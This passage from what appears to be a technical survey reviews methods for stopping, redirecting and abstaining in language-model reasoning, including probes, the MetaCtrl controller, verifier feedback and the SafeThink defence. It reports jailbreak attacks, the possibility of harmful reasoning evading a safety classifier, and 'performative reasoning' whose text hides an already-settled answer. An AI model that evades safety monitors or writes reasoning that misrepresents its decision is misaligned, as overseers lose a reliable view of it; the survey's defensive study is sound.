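A perfect probe for correctness would stop at checkpoint 3 and do better than full reasoning. But training it requires an answer key, and in this example it would have to recognise that an answer was correct even though the model later abandoned it. The probe also wouldn't shorten the reasoning on questions the model never solves, because every label on those traces is 0.

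A perfect probe for the arrival of the final answer would stop at checkpoint 5 and return 20, the same wrong answer as full reasoning, but sooner. It could never lose a correct answer, so its lost-correct risk would be zero, and it would shorten the hopeless traces too. Its labels need no answer key. The price is that a high output says nothing directly about whether the answer is right. (A designer can also match the label to the lost-correct risk itself, and count a stop as an error only if full reasoning would have been right and the current answer is wrong.)

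Nagle and colleagues rejected training the probe to predict the exact stopping point because almost every label would be 0. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, a probe that always outputs 0 is right 99.99% of the time, but they say it fails to learn any exit point. Giving the single positive label a very large weight in training would offset the imbalance, but the result would then depend on having marked exactly the right token. With the arrival label, every token after the answer is labeled 1, so the probe has many positive examples to learn from and can still stop later if it misses the first moment.

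The designer must then find where in the trace the model reaches its answer. One method is to request a provisional answer at every checkpoint and compare it with the final one. Doing this at every token would be too slow. Nagle and colleagues estimate that a trace of 8,000 tokens would take over two hours at one second per request. The replies are also noisy. *BLADE* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether the trace so far supports a reliably correct answer. To label a checkpoint, it requests several completions and keeps the label only if they all agree.

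Another method is to search the text for the answer. Nagle and colleagues used a second language model for this because simple matching does badly. If the answer is 42, that number may turn up earlier in an unrelated calculation, and a Python function may never appear in one piece.

They also compared two training labels by retraining probes from Thought Calibration, a method that also sets its threshold to bound the risk of a wrong stop. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a probe trained to predict correctness kept 93.9% of the average trace and reached 90.1% accuracy, while a probe trained to predict agreement with the final answer kept 72.1% and reached 88.2%. On AIME 2025, the agreement probe was much less accurate (43.1% against 65.8%), but it also kept much less of the trace (54.6% against 81.5%). Because the two probes stopped at different points, the results don't show which label gives higher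 accuracy for the same saving.

### TERMINATOR

For each controlled model, Nagle and colleagues collected three traces for each of 36,933 problems in mathematics, programming and science, about 110,800 traces in total. A second language model extracted the final answer, located the first passage that derived it and checked the passage, trying again if the check failed. For Qwen3-8B, this worked on 74.8% of the traces. The discarded traces had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for those kept, so the probe learned mostly from shorter reasoning. The researchers read 30 marked traces from difficult benchmarks and found a real derivation before the marked position in 29.

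In use, the probe gives an output at every token, and the reasoning ends when a majority of the last ten outputs exceed 0.7. At least six tokens must therefore pass after the answer arrives, a trivial delay compared with waiting for several paragraphs to agree. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, TERMINATOR | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, TERMINATOR |
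|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1% | 90.7% | 5,037 | 2,425 |
| HumanEval | 94.9% | 95.7% | 3,792 | 2,716 |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 55.7% | 8,594 | 7,543 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 69.4% | 14,499 | 10,970 |

On MATH-500, the probe halved the number of tokens generated with almost no loss of accuracy. With one request at a time, the average response time fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, even though running the probe slowed generation by about a tenth.

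The five-point loss on AIME 2025 is more serious, and the timing of the exits suggests that the probe has trouble with long derivations, many of which the filtering had removed from its training data. In 34% of the AIME traces, the answer appeared in the last fifth of the reasoning, and the probe's median exit in that group came before the answer. On MATH-500, the median exit came before the answer only when the answer appeared in the last 30% of the trace, as it did in 7% of traces.

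A model stopped at the right place can also give the wrong reply. Nagle and colleagues report that the model occasionally replies with a different answer from the one it had just reached. Nguyen and colleagues found that some models kept reasoning in the reply after the software had closed the trace, which reduces the saving.

TERMINATOR balanced accuracy and token use better than the methods it was compared with in most tests, but the size of its lead is doubtful. One of those methods, DEER, scored only 21.4% on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-8B, less than a third of the score for full reasoning, whereas other groups have found that DEER scores close to full reasoning on similar mathematics problems. The comparison also did not include a static budget.

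Nagle and colleagues also argue that a probe must check every token. A version that used the same labels but could stop only at paragraph breaks averaged 61.9% accuracy over the four benchmarks, compared with 77.9% for the every-token probe. However, they left the threshold unchanged, so the paragraph-break version kept 24.1% of the average trace, compared with 67.8%. A stricter threshold might have recovered much of the difference in accuracy.

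Preparation took an estimated 1,416 GPU-hours, most of it spent labelling the traces. If the probe saves 30% of the tokens on 16,000-token traces, it would save that much compute after about 200,000 questions. Each new model needs its own probe, and Nagle and colleagues do not expect a probe to work on another model family without further training.

### Performative reasoning

Boppana and colleagues wanted to know whether the written reasoning keeps pace with what the hidden states contain. They studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and tried to predict each model's final choice from unfinished traces in three ways:

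- an attention probe read the hidden states;
- the software cut the trace and requested a provisional answer;
- another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the option that the reasoning was heading for, or gave no prediction.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the provisional answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning: the model's answer can already be decoded with high confidence, but the text continues as if the question were open. For example, on a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe had over 90% confidence in one option before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

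The effect was measured by comparing how quickly the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where the two rose at nearly the same rate. Part of the gap may come from instructing the text reader to give no prediction when in doubt. But the same instructions applied to both benchmarks, so they cannot easily explain why the gap almost vanished on GPQA Diamond's harder questions.

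The probe's output can then be used to decide when to stop. When Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its original performance on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of performance and used 50% fewer tokens. The probe was trained only on MMLU questions, so the GPQA result is some evidence that it transfers, although both benchmarks offer four options. On GPT-OSS, the transferred probe was overconfident.

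These figures rely on thresholds that differ between the benchmarks, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. The returned answer was also the probe's prediction, not a reply from the model. That works when the answer is one of four letters, but not when it is a number, a proof or a program.

The results also don't show that hidden states hold more information than a provisional answer. Early in DeepSeek-R1's traces, when the probe and the provisional answer disagreed, the provisional answer was right more often. The probe did better on smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which may perform poorly when their reasoning is cut off. For the largest models, the probe's main advantage may be that it avoids the extra request.

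### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues looked for the moment at which the answer settles. They used three open-weight models, cut each trace after every sentence, and recorded the provisional answer and the model's confidence in it. Each sentence then received one of three labels:

- no guess, if confidence was below a threshold halfway between its value without reasoning and its value after full reasoning;
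- mid-guess, if confidence was above the threshold but the answer differed from the final one;
- final guess, if confidence was above the threshold and the answer matched the final one.

This is the arrival label with one addition, because the probe also learns to recognise a confident answer that the model will later abandon.

The commitment boundary is the sentence where confidence rises most. Its position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. One experiment tested whether the text after the boundary still mattered by changing a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When the changes came after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When only the text up to the boundary was kept and the numbers there were changed, the answer stayed the same in 61%.

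This comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion, because the model could still read an intact derivation when only the later text changed. Altering half of the numbers after the boundary still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text has some influence, at least when it contains errors.

They trained attention probes on half of the MATH-500 traces. The reasoning ends when the probe predicts "final guess" for two sentences in a row, so a single mistaken prediction cannot end it. They call this a two-step tolerance window. The probes were not trained on the other datasets in the table, which are AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles).

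| Model | Questions | Stopped before the boundary | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 6% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Three other datasets | 3–20% | 6–35% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | Three other datasets | 0–21% | 13–55% |

The paper's figures for Gemma 4 on MATH-500 conflict, with 16% early stops in one place and 5% in another.

The ranges show that the probe transferred well to some datasets and badly to others. On ZebraLogic, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while the probe saved only 6% of the tokens. Scalena and colleagues call the accuracy losses outside the training data small, but few operators would accept a loss of 11 percentage points for so small a saving.

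The length of the window also matters. On MATH-500, stopping at the first "final guess" saved 39% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens but lowered its accuracy from 80% to about 71%, or 89% of the original. Requiring five in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

As a baseline, Scalena and colleagues cut every trace at a fixed fraction of its own length, between 50% and 95%. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell as low as 57%, and the probe did better at every level of saving on every dataset, so it must respond to something specific in each trace. But this baseline is weaker than a static budget, because cutting at half-length shortens an efficient 300-token solution by the same proportion as a rambling 10,000-token one, while a static budget leaves the short solution intact. An operator also couldn't use a fixed fraction, because nobody knows the length of a trace until it ends.

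### From a decodable answer to a decision to stop

There are several gaps in the inference from performative reasoning to safe early exit, which assumes that the rest of the trace is waste if the model already has the answer.

A probe that predicts the model's answer does not necessarily detect whether that answer is right. In Nagle and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answers 58% of GPQA questions correctly, so stopping it with even a perfect arrival probe would still leave the other 42% wrong. This is dangerous if someone treats the probe's confidence as confidence that the answer is right, for instance when deciding which replies a human should check.

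The answer can also change after the probe becomes confident. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, the probe's confidence in one answer to a question about Python 3 rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's reasoning identified that answer as following the rules of Python 2, and both the text and the probe switched to another. A controller with a threshold of 85% would have stopped on the wrong answer. Such reversals seem to be less common when confidence is high from beginning to end. In traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, backtracking and similar turns were less than half as frequent per step as in the others. But a controller must decide whether to stop while the trace is still running, when confidence could still fall.

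More reasoning can also make answers less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues sampled eight answers at each of several random points in a trace and found that correctness sometimes fell at later points by more than chance would explain. A probe trained on arrival labels cannot learn to stop before such a fall, because its target is the model's last answer.

Another problem is that a probe may decode an option the model is discussing rather than a conclusion it has reached. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined the moment just before a model names a wrong candidate on its way to the right answer. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to be named and another to predict the final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic puzzles, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The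 final answer became decodable mainly when the model was about to write it.

The result reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning mode on. The final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate the model would name, which agrees with Boppana and colleagues. The model, task and probe all differed between the two tests, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Anyone building a stopping probe can run the same check by training a second probe to predict the next candidate.

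*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that decoding an answer early does not show that the model currently prefers it or that later computation will leave it unchanged. The paper recommends comparing the probe with the model's provisional answers and checking whether those answers persist. Some evidence does suggest that models make real early decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Altering the hidden states along the direction associated with that decision reversed the behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

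The choice of questions can also raise or lower the measured savings. Boppana and colleagues note that MMLU mainly tests recall, and DeepSeek-R1 could often give its eventual answer before doing any reasoning. Much of the 68% saving may therefore come from questions that needed little reasoning, where an operator could save even more by turning reasoning off in advance. Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model was already right without reasoning, so their savings are probably lower than they would be on ordinary traffic. A probe is most useful when easy and hard questions arrive together and can't be told apart in advance, but neither study tested it on such a mixture.

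## Changing course instead of stopping: controllers that redirect the reasoning

A redirecting controller can insert a short instruction when the reasoning is long-winded but unfinished, or when it contains a mistake that more reasoning could fix. A controller that can only stop the trace has no good option in these cases. But the inserted instruction may also disrupt reasoning that was going well.

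### MetaCtrl: a small controller with four actions

Wen and colleagues built the most complete example, MetaCtrl, in September 2026. Its controller is a language model with 4 billion parameters, and the controlled model keeps its weights unchanged. The controlled model writes its first step without interference. From then on, generation pauses at each paragraph break that follows a full stop or a question mark. The controller reads the problem and the reasoning so far and picks one of four actions:

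| Action | Text added to the trace |
|---|---|
| Continue | None |
| Fast think | A request to keep only the essential derivation and avoid repetition |
| Skip think | A request to go to the answer with the minimum necessary reasoning |
| Stop think | A statement that the reasoning is sufficient, with a request to state the conclusion |

Even "stop think" lets the model write its conclusion in a limited amount of text before the reasoning ends.

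One MATH-500 problem asks how many handshakes there are if six witches each shake hands with ten sorcerers and there are no other handshakes. Without a controller, the model multiplied six by ten, then counted again by subtraction, tested smaller numbers and finished after 2,479 tokens. With MetaCtrl, the controller chose "continue", "skip think" and "stop think", and the model reached the same answer, 60, in 409 tokens. Wen and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the method, so it is more flattering than a typical one.

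### Rewarding short traces only when they are correct

Nobody knows the right action at each checkpoint, so there are no labels to train on. Wen and colleagues instead used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem:

1. Run the controlled model on a training problem eight times, with the controller drawing its actions at random from its current probabilities.
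2. Give each finished trace a reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each. The result is the trace's advantage.
4. Adjust the controller so that the actions in traces with a positive advantage become more likely and those in traces with a negative advantage become less likely.

During training, the controlled model always picks its most probable token, so the differences between the eight traces come from the controller's choices. But every action in a trace receives the same advantage, so a pointless instruction in a trace that ended well also becomes more likely. Only many repetitions can average this out.

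The reward for a correct trace is R = 1 + 0.5 · e, and for a wrong one it is R = −1. The term e measures brevity:

e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

Here L is the number of tokens the controlled model generated, and L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct traces in the group. If L_max and L_min are equal, e is 0.

The example below uses the paper's coefficients (1, −1 and 0.5) with a made-up group of four traces. The average reward is 0.69.

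| Trace | e | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1.5 | +0.81 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.56 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0 | 1 | +0.31 |
| Wrong, any length | none | −1 | −1.69 |

The controller gains nothing by ending a trace early with a wrong answer or by shortening a trace that was going to fail anyway, although such failing traces are often the longest. Because e depends only on a trace's position within its group, the shortest correct trace gets the full bonus whether it saved 2,000 tokens or 20.

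The reward still allows a fair amount of risk. Suppose the controller can either leave a trace alone and be sure of a correct answer at the maximum length, for a reward of 1, or push for the minimum length and lose the answer with probability p. Pushing for the minimum length has an expected reward of 1.5(1 − p) − p, which is higher than 1 whenever p is below 20%. This calculation ignores how one trace changes the group's average during training, but it gives a rough idea of how many correct answers would be lost for brevity under each setting.

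Wen and colleagues trained further controllers with other coefficients. In the table, the fourth column applies the same calculation to each:

| Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Brevity bonus | Highest risk worth taking | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 14% | 90.8% | 1,921 | 44.0% |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 17% | 88.8% | 1,739 | 40.7% |
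| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 20% | 88.0% | 1,644 | 56.7% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 85.8% | 1,553 | 40.7% |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 33% | 82.0% | 1,284 | 30.7% |
| No controller | | | | 85.2% | 2,857 | 50.0% |

On MATH-500, accuracy and length both fall steadily as the acceptable risk rises, so the coefficients seem to control the tradeoff between them. An operator who cares more about losing correct answers than about saving tokens could raise the reward for a correct answer. The AIME column does not follow this pattern, and its only high value comes from the setting that Wen and colleagues adopted.

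### How far to trust the results

The main results are averages over four benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and a set of olympiad-level problems. Wen and colleagues trained the controller with the first model in the table and used it on the other three without further training.

| Controlled model | Accuracy, uncontrolled | Accuracy, MetaCtrl | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47.3% |
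| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 53.7% |

The saving is the stronger result. It was close to half for all four models, and it ranged from 33% to 72% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

The accuracy gain is less convincing because over 70% of the 7-billion-parameter model's average gain comes from two doubtful results, on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond.

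On AIME 2024, the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is two more problems solved out of 30, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved one fewer with the controller. Wen and colleagues also trained or tested eight variants of the controller, with other rewards, checkpoints, actions or starting weights. All eight scored between 22.7% and 44.0%, below the uncontrolled model. A single run of 30 problems cannot produce a score such as 40.7%, so such scores must be averages over repeated runs, whereas 56.7% could come from one run with 17 correct answers. The chosen setting may well do worse on a repeat.

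On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 42.4%. But ACTS, a competing controller that Wen and colleagues ran themselves, scored 40.9% on the same model while generating about as many tokens as the uncontrolled model. This suggests the uncontrolled score is too low, perhaps because of how the tests were set up. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 37.4% with a controller and 26.3% without one, which is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

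Two features of the tests could explain part of the gain. Wen and colleagues took most comparison figures from two earlier papers, and they had the controlled model always choose the most probable next token. This kind of decoding can trap a reasoning model in a loop, which an inserted sentence may break. The gain could be smaller under ordinary random sampling.

MetaCtrl compared well with stopping rules. On Qwen3-8B, DEER saved 32.4% of the tokens at 68.0% accuracy, and ASAG, a rule that combines confidence with attention patterns, saved 31.2% at 69.9%. The comparison did not include a static budget, which Dong and colleagues found hard to beat.

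The reward counts only the controlled model's tokens, so it leaves out the computation used by the controller. The reported lengths include the controller's output, which is one short line per checkpoint, but they don't measure the work of reading the trace, which is most of what the controller does. Response times include both. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the average time per problem fell from 31.6 seconds to 15.4 with the controller on a second GPU, and to 16.0 with both models on one GPU. Across two models and three benchmarks, the single-GPU setup cut the time by an average of 57.3%. The controller still takes up memory that a busy server could otherwise use to handle more requests at once.

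Training mainly made the controller intervene less often. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the untrained version chose "fast think" at 86.9% of checkpoints and "continue" at 0.6%. After training, these figures were 7.6% and 77.2%. Larger general-purpose models did not choose actions as well when Wen and colleagues used them as controllers without training. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna chose the actions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 76.4%, nearly nine points below its score with no controller.

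### Choosing between possible next steps

MetaCtrl commits to an instruction before it knows what the model will write in response. Yang, Si and colleagues, in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, take the opposite approach. The group, which also developed DEER, sorts reasoning steps into six kinds, such as progression, summary and verification, and associates each with typical opening words. At a checkpoint, the model writes several versions of the next step, one continuing naturally and the others starting with phrases such as "Okay, moving on". The software then keeps the version with the highest score:

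score = α · (inverse perplexity) + (1 − α) · (reasoning depth)

The software first puts perplexity and depth on a common scale. Perplexity is low when the model gave its own words a high probability. Depth measures how much the next-token probabilities change between the model's early layers and its last one, on the theory that a large change reflects more processing. Yang and colleagues added depth because choosing by perplexity alone could lead the model to repeat itself. They also use the entropy of a step's first token to decide when to intervene, so the software doesn't have to branch at every paragraph.

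On six mathematics and science benchmarks, the method produced traces 40.5–50.4% as long as the originals, with comparable or better accuracy. These lengths exclude the rejected branches, which also take compute. A simpler version that inserted phrases in a fixed pattern shortened the reasoning on easy problems but lost accuracy on hard ones.

The case for discouraging verification rests partly on the finding that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on MATH-500 contained 12.5 times as many verification steps as its correct ones. As with longer responses, this may only mean that a model checks more when it is stuck. Removing the verification steps from finished traces is a better test, and the model could still reach correct conclusions without them. But any mistakes the checks had caught were already corrected in the rest of the trace.

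*Active Inference Control* uses a far smaller component to make the decision, a boosted-tree classifier, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier takes the internal embeddings of Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 model as input and selects whether to continue, terminate on a confident solution or intervene in a failing path. The paper claims significantly higher accuracy than an s1 baseline on GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The classifier takes very little compute to run but, like a probe, would probably need retraining for each new model. It must also detect failing paths, which is harder than detecting repetitive ones.

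### Feeding errors back into the trace

None of these controllers can tell the model what it got wrong. For tasks with checkable rules, a verifier can. Bhat, Chanda and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, use one in the following loop:

1. After a set number of line breaks, copy the trace and ask the copy to list its intermediate results in a fixed format.
2. Pass the list to a verifier while the original trace continues.
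3. If the verifier finds no error, discard the copy. The output is the same as it would have been without any check.
4. If it finds an error, roll the original trace back to the point where the error occurred, insert the verifier's feedback and resume.

In a maze, for example, the copy lists the moves made so far, and the verifier checks that each one lands on an open cell. If the seventh move runs into a wall, the software deletes everything from that move onwards and tells the model why. Unlike an instruction in MetaCtrl, this removes the faulty reasoning from the context. An error means discarding any text the model wrote while the verifier was working, but when there is no error the model does not have to wait.

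Bhat and colleagues tested the system on arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles, mazes, spatial questions and programs with formal proofs. It raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points while using less than 1.5 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning. The method helped most on mazes and spatial questions, where intermediate steps can break rules in ways that a check of the final answer would miss. Without a verifier, the same loop can compare successive answers and stop when they agree, which cut token use by up to 30% with no loss of accuracy.

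The approach requires a verifier, and most questions people ask a language model don't have one. The copy must also accurately list the moves the trace relies on, because otherwise the verifier checks the wrong ones.

*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) shows how a controller can fail when it cannot get a good description of the reasoning. The more elaborate of its two designs keeps a structured record of goals, assumptions and evidence, and uses rules to switch between five modes (explore, execute, verify, recover and consolidate). Four operators inspect or change the reasoning. A language model fills in the record, but for 84% of problems it recorded no evidence. With so little to act on, the operators fired on at most 5% of steps, and the system never reached its final mode.

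Huang tested this design with two open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters on 300 problems from six domains. It solved 15.0% on average, the same as asking the models to reason step by step. Removing the operators raised the average to 16.7%. It reached 28.0% only when he removed most of the design and sent two types of problem, olympiad mathematics and financial tables, to ordinary Python code.

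Asking the model to supervise itself did no better. In a pilot with the same two models, Huang inserted a checklist every three steps, and 90 of the 100 responses he audited reported no problems. The checklist changed the answer in one of 120 runs. Neither model was trained to reason at length, and a newer one might fill in the record or the checklist more usefully. But anyone building a controller with many modes should first measure how often each mode is used.

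### Steering away from harmful reasoning

Redirection can also make a model safer. A safety classifier can end generation when the text turns harmful, but inserting a reminder gives the model a chance to finish with a safe reply. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, tested this on six open-weight models that accept images as well as text. Their method, SafeThink, works one reasoning step at a time:

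1. The model proposes its next step.
2. A safety model, Llama-Guard-3, scores the reasoning including that step, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0, the step stays.
4. If the score is lower, the software rejects the step, adds the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model write the step again.

When Ghosal and colleagues left out the phrase, the result fell below the threshold even when they sampled up to 20 alternatives for a step and kept the safest. Two samples were enough with the phrase. "Wait, think again", which does not mention safety, did not raise the score above the threshold either. The models could evidently write safe continuations but assigned them almost no probability under attack.

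The experiments used jailbreaks, which are prompts or images designed to get around a model's safety training. On one benchmark, attacks on LlamaV-o1 succeeded 63.3% of the time without protection and 5.7% with SafeThink. Ghosal and colleagues then allowed steering only during the first few steps. In the three combinations of model and benchmark they tried, most of the improvement came within three steps, often within two. They argue that a harmful plan forms early and later steps fill it in, so changing the plan changes everything after it.

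Redirecting the reasoning may be better than cutting it short. In a comparison across five of the models, a defence that skipped the reasoning reduced average attack success from 44.0% to 31.1% but lowered mathematical accuracy from 63.5% to 54.4%. SafeThink reduced attack success to 5.3%, left accuracy unchanged, and added between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds per response.

These figures probably overstate the protection in real use. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 samples from the four benchmarks they then tested it on. The attacks also predate SafeThink, so they don't show what happens when an attacker writes harmful reasoning that the safety model scores as harmless. The accuracy test used mathematics problems, which rarely look dangerous. Harmless questions about poisons, weapons or security flaws would be a better test of false alarms, because an unnecessary reminder there could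 turn a useful answer into a refusal.

### When the inserted text does damage

All of these methods assume that a model can continue sensibly after an interruption. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They recorded full traces for mathematics and programming problems, cut them at points between 10% and 90% of their length, and interrupted the model in one of three ways.

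The models often kept reasoning in the answer after the software had closed the reasoning trace, as Nguyen and colleagues also found. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage, and on hard problems it made some answers up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, forcing the model to start writing code immediately did not help, because it reasoned in the comments. Counting only the tokens before the end-of-thinking marker will therefore overstate how many tokens a controller saves.

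Asking the model to hurry did little harm on easy problems. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes ended their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, a failure that Wu and colleagues call panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the request came near the end of the reasoning trace, some models used more tokens responding to it than they would have needed to finish.

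**Changing the problem.** The model began with an altered version of the problem and received a correction part-way through. For instance, a programming task might give the range of scores as 0 to y, and the correction would change it to 1 to y. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and it fell most when the correction came late. In most failures, the model questioned the correction and continued its original reasoning.

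The 60% figure does not apply directly to a controller like MetaCtrl, which never changes the problem. It is more relevant to systems such as interwhen, whose feedback contains new information that the model has to use. Rolling back the trace may help, because it leaves less old reasoning that could conflict with the feedback.

Panic is the more direct concern for MetaCtrl, because two of its actions in effect ask the model to hurry. Yet Qwen3-8B, one of the models that showed panic in Wu and colleagues' tests, was on average slightly more accurate under MetaCtrl, most likely because the trained controller makes these requests sparingly and at suitable moments. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 22.7% when Wen and colleagues moved the checkpoints to transition words, and was between 30.0% and 36.7% when they used large untrained models as controllers. The available instructions were the same in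 every case, so timing and frequency seem to matter at least as much as wording.

Wording helps the model accept new information. After the correction, Wu and colleagues added a sentence, phrased as the model's own thought, saying it had verified the update. This removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only part of it on AIME, and Qwen3-8B remained fragile on programming tasks. Phrasing text as the model's own thought doesn't seem to prevent panic, since the request to hurry was already phrased that way.

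### Training the model to give and obey signals

If models respond unpredictably to interruptions, one solution is to train them to handle interruptions. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, teach the controlled model to use three short markers, or cues. The answer cue introduces a new provisional answer, the continue cue comes before more reasoning, and the stop cue marks the end. A controller can read the cues to follow the reasoning, and it can replace one cue with another to change what the model does next. Unlike the other methods in this section, this one changes the controlled model's weights.

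Cui and colleagues created the training data by cutting existing traces after every paragraph and requesting a provisional answer. They inserted an answer and its cues into the trace only where the answer differed from the previous one, then fine-tuned the model on the result. The controller can therefore wait for the answer to change instead of checking every paragraph. Instructions or reinforcement learning alone did not produce the same behaviour.

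The fine-tuned models performed as well as the originals or better. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 62.5% to 69.2%, which again is only two problems out of 30. To see whether the models obeyed, Cui and colleagues swapped the continue and stop cues at 100 points of each kind and counted how often the model did what the new cue called for:

| Task | Model | Obeyed "continue" | Obeyed "stop" |
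|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | GLM-Z1-9B | 34.4% | 100% |
| Cooking game | Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 55.0% |
| Cooking game | GLM-Z1-9B | 75.5% | 63.5% |
| Hazard grid | Qwen3-8B | 97.0% | 100% |
| Hazard grid | GLM-Z1-9B | 87.0% | 98.0% |

On mathematics problems, the models stopped reliably when cued, but they usually did not continue when cued to do so after settling on an answer. When Qwen3-8B did continue, it never changed its answer. In the cooking game, a text adventure in which the model gathers ingredients and prepares a meal, the stop cue had almost no effect at the first provisional answer. An operator would need to run this test for each new task, since how well a model follows the cues on one task is a poor guide to how well it will follow them on another.

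To save computation, Cui and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B, with its own reasoning turned off, to decide when the reasoning should stop. Using only the information in the cues, it removed up to 50% of the wasted tokens on mathematics problems, which is a smaller share of all tokens.

The safety result is more impressive. In the hazard grid, the model has to reach a series of objects without stepping on forbidden tiles, and it fails if it commits too many violations. A rule-based controller checked each proposed action as it appeared after an answer cue. If the model settled on an unsafe action, the controller carried out the latest safe one from the same trace instead. It found a safe alternative in 80% of such traces, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%. Controllers based on language models did much worse because they struggled to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.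 The cues made each action easy to check, but the 96% success rate also required rules that could judge whether an action was safe, and such rules are much easier to write for a grid than for a conversation.

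## Giving up on questions the model is unlikely to answer

A controller that abstains has to predict how the reasoning would end, whereas one that stops on a settled answer only has to judge the model's current answer. Low confidence in a provisional answer halfway through a hard problem may mean that the model is unlikely to solve it or only that it hasn't finished, and a confidence threshold cannot distinguish between the two.

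The classical theory of abstention covers a single decision about a single answer, so it doesn't settle when a model should give up partway through its reasoning. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) gives a version of the theory known as Chow's rejection rule. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and λ for abstaining, the system should abstain when its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − λ or less. With λ = 0.6, the threshold is 40%. A controller that applied this rule to an unfinished trace would give up on many multi-step problems, because no answer may exceed 40% until late in the reasoning.

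A controller can test both whether to accept an answer and whether to give up. The Conformal Thinking method, for example, uses an upper threshold for the first test and a lower one for the second.

### The value-threshold rule

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, base the decision on the value function, which is the average reward the model can expect if it continues from the current text:

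V = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Here x is the question, y is a finished response, and the average covers all the ways the model might complete what it has written so far. The reward r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term with β is a cost for drifting away from a reference model: π and π_ref are the probabilities that the controlled model and the reference model give to the response. The controller abstains when

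V < F

where F is the reward of the fallback. If a human expert would answer correctly 90% of the time, and each referral costs half of what a correct answer is worth, F is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The β term comes from how developers train language models and has little to do with stopping. Davidov and colleagues set β to 0 in their experiments, which reduces V to the probability that the final answer will be correct. The formula has no penalty for using more tokens, so saving computation is a side effect of the rule.

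The example below uses invented values for four responses, each of which would take 500 tokens to finish.

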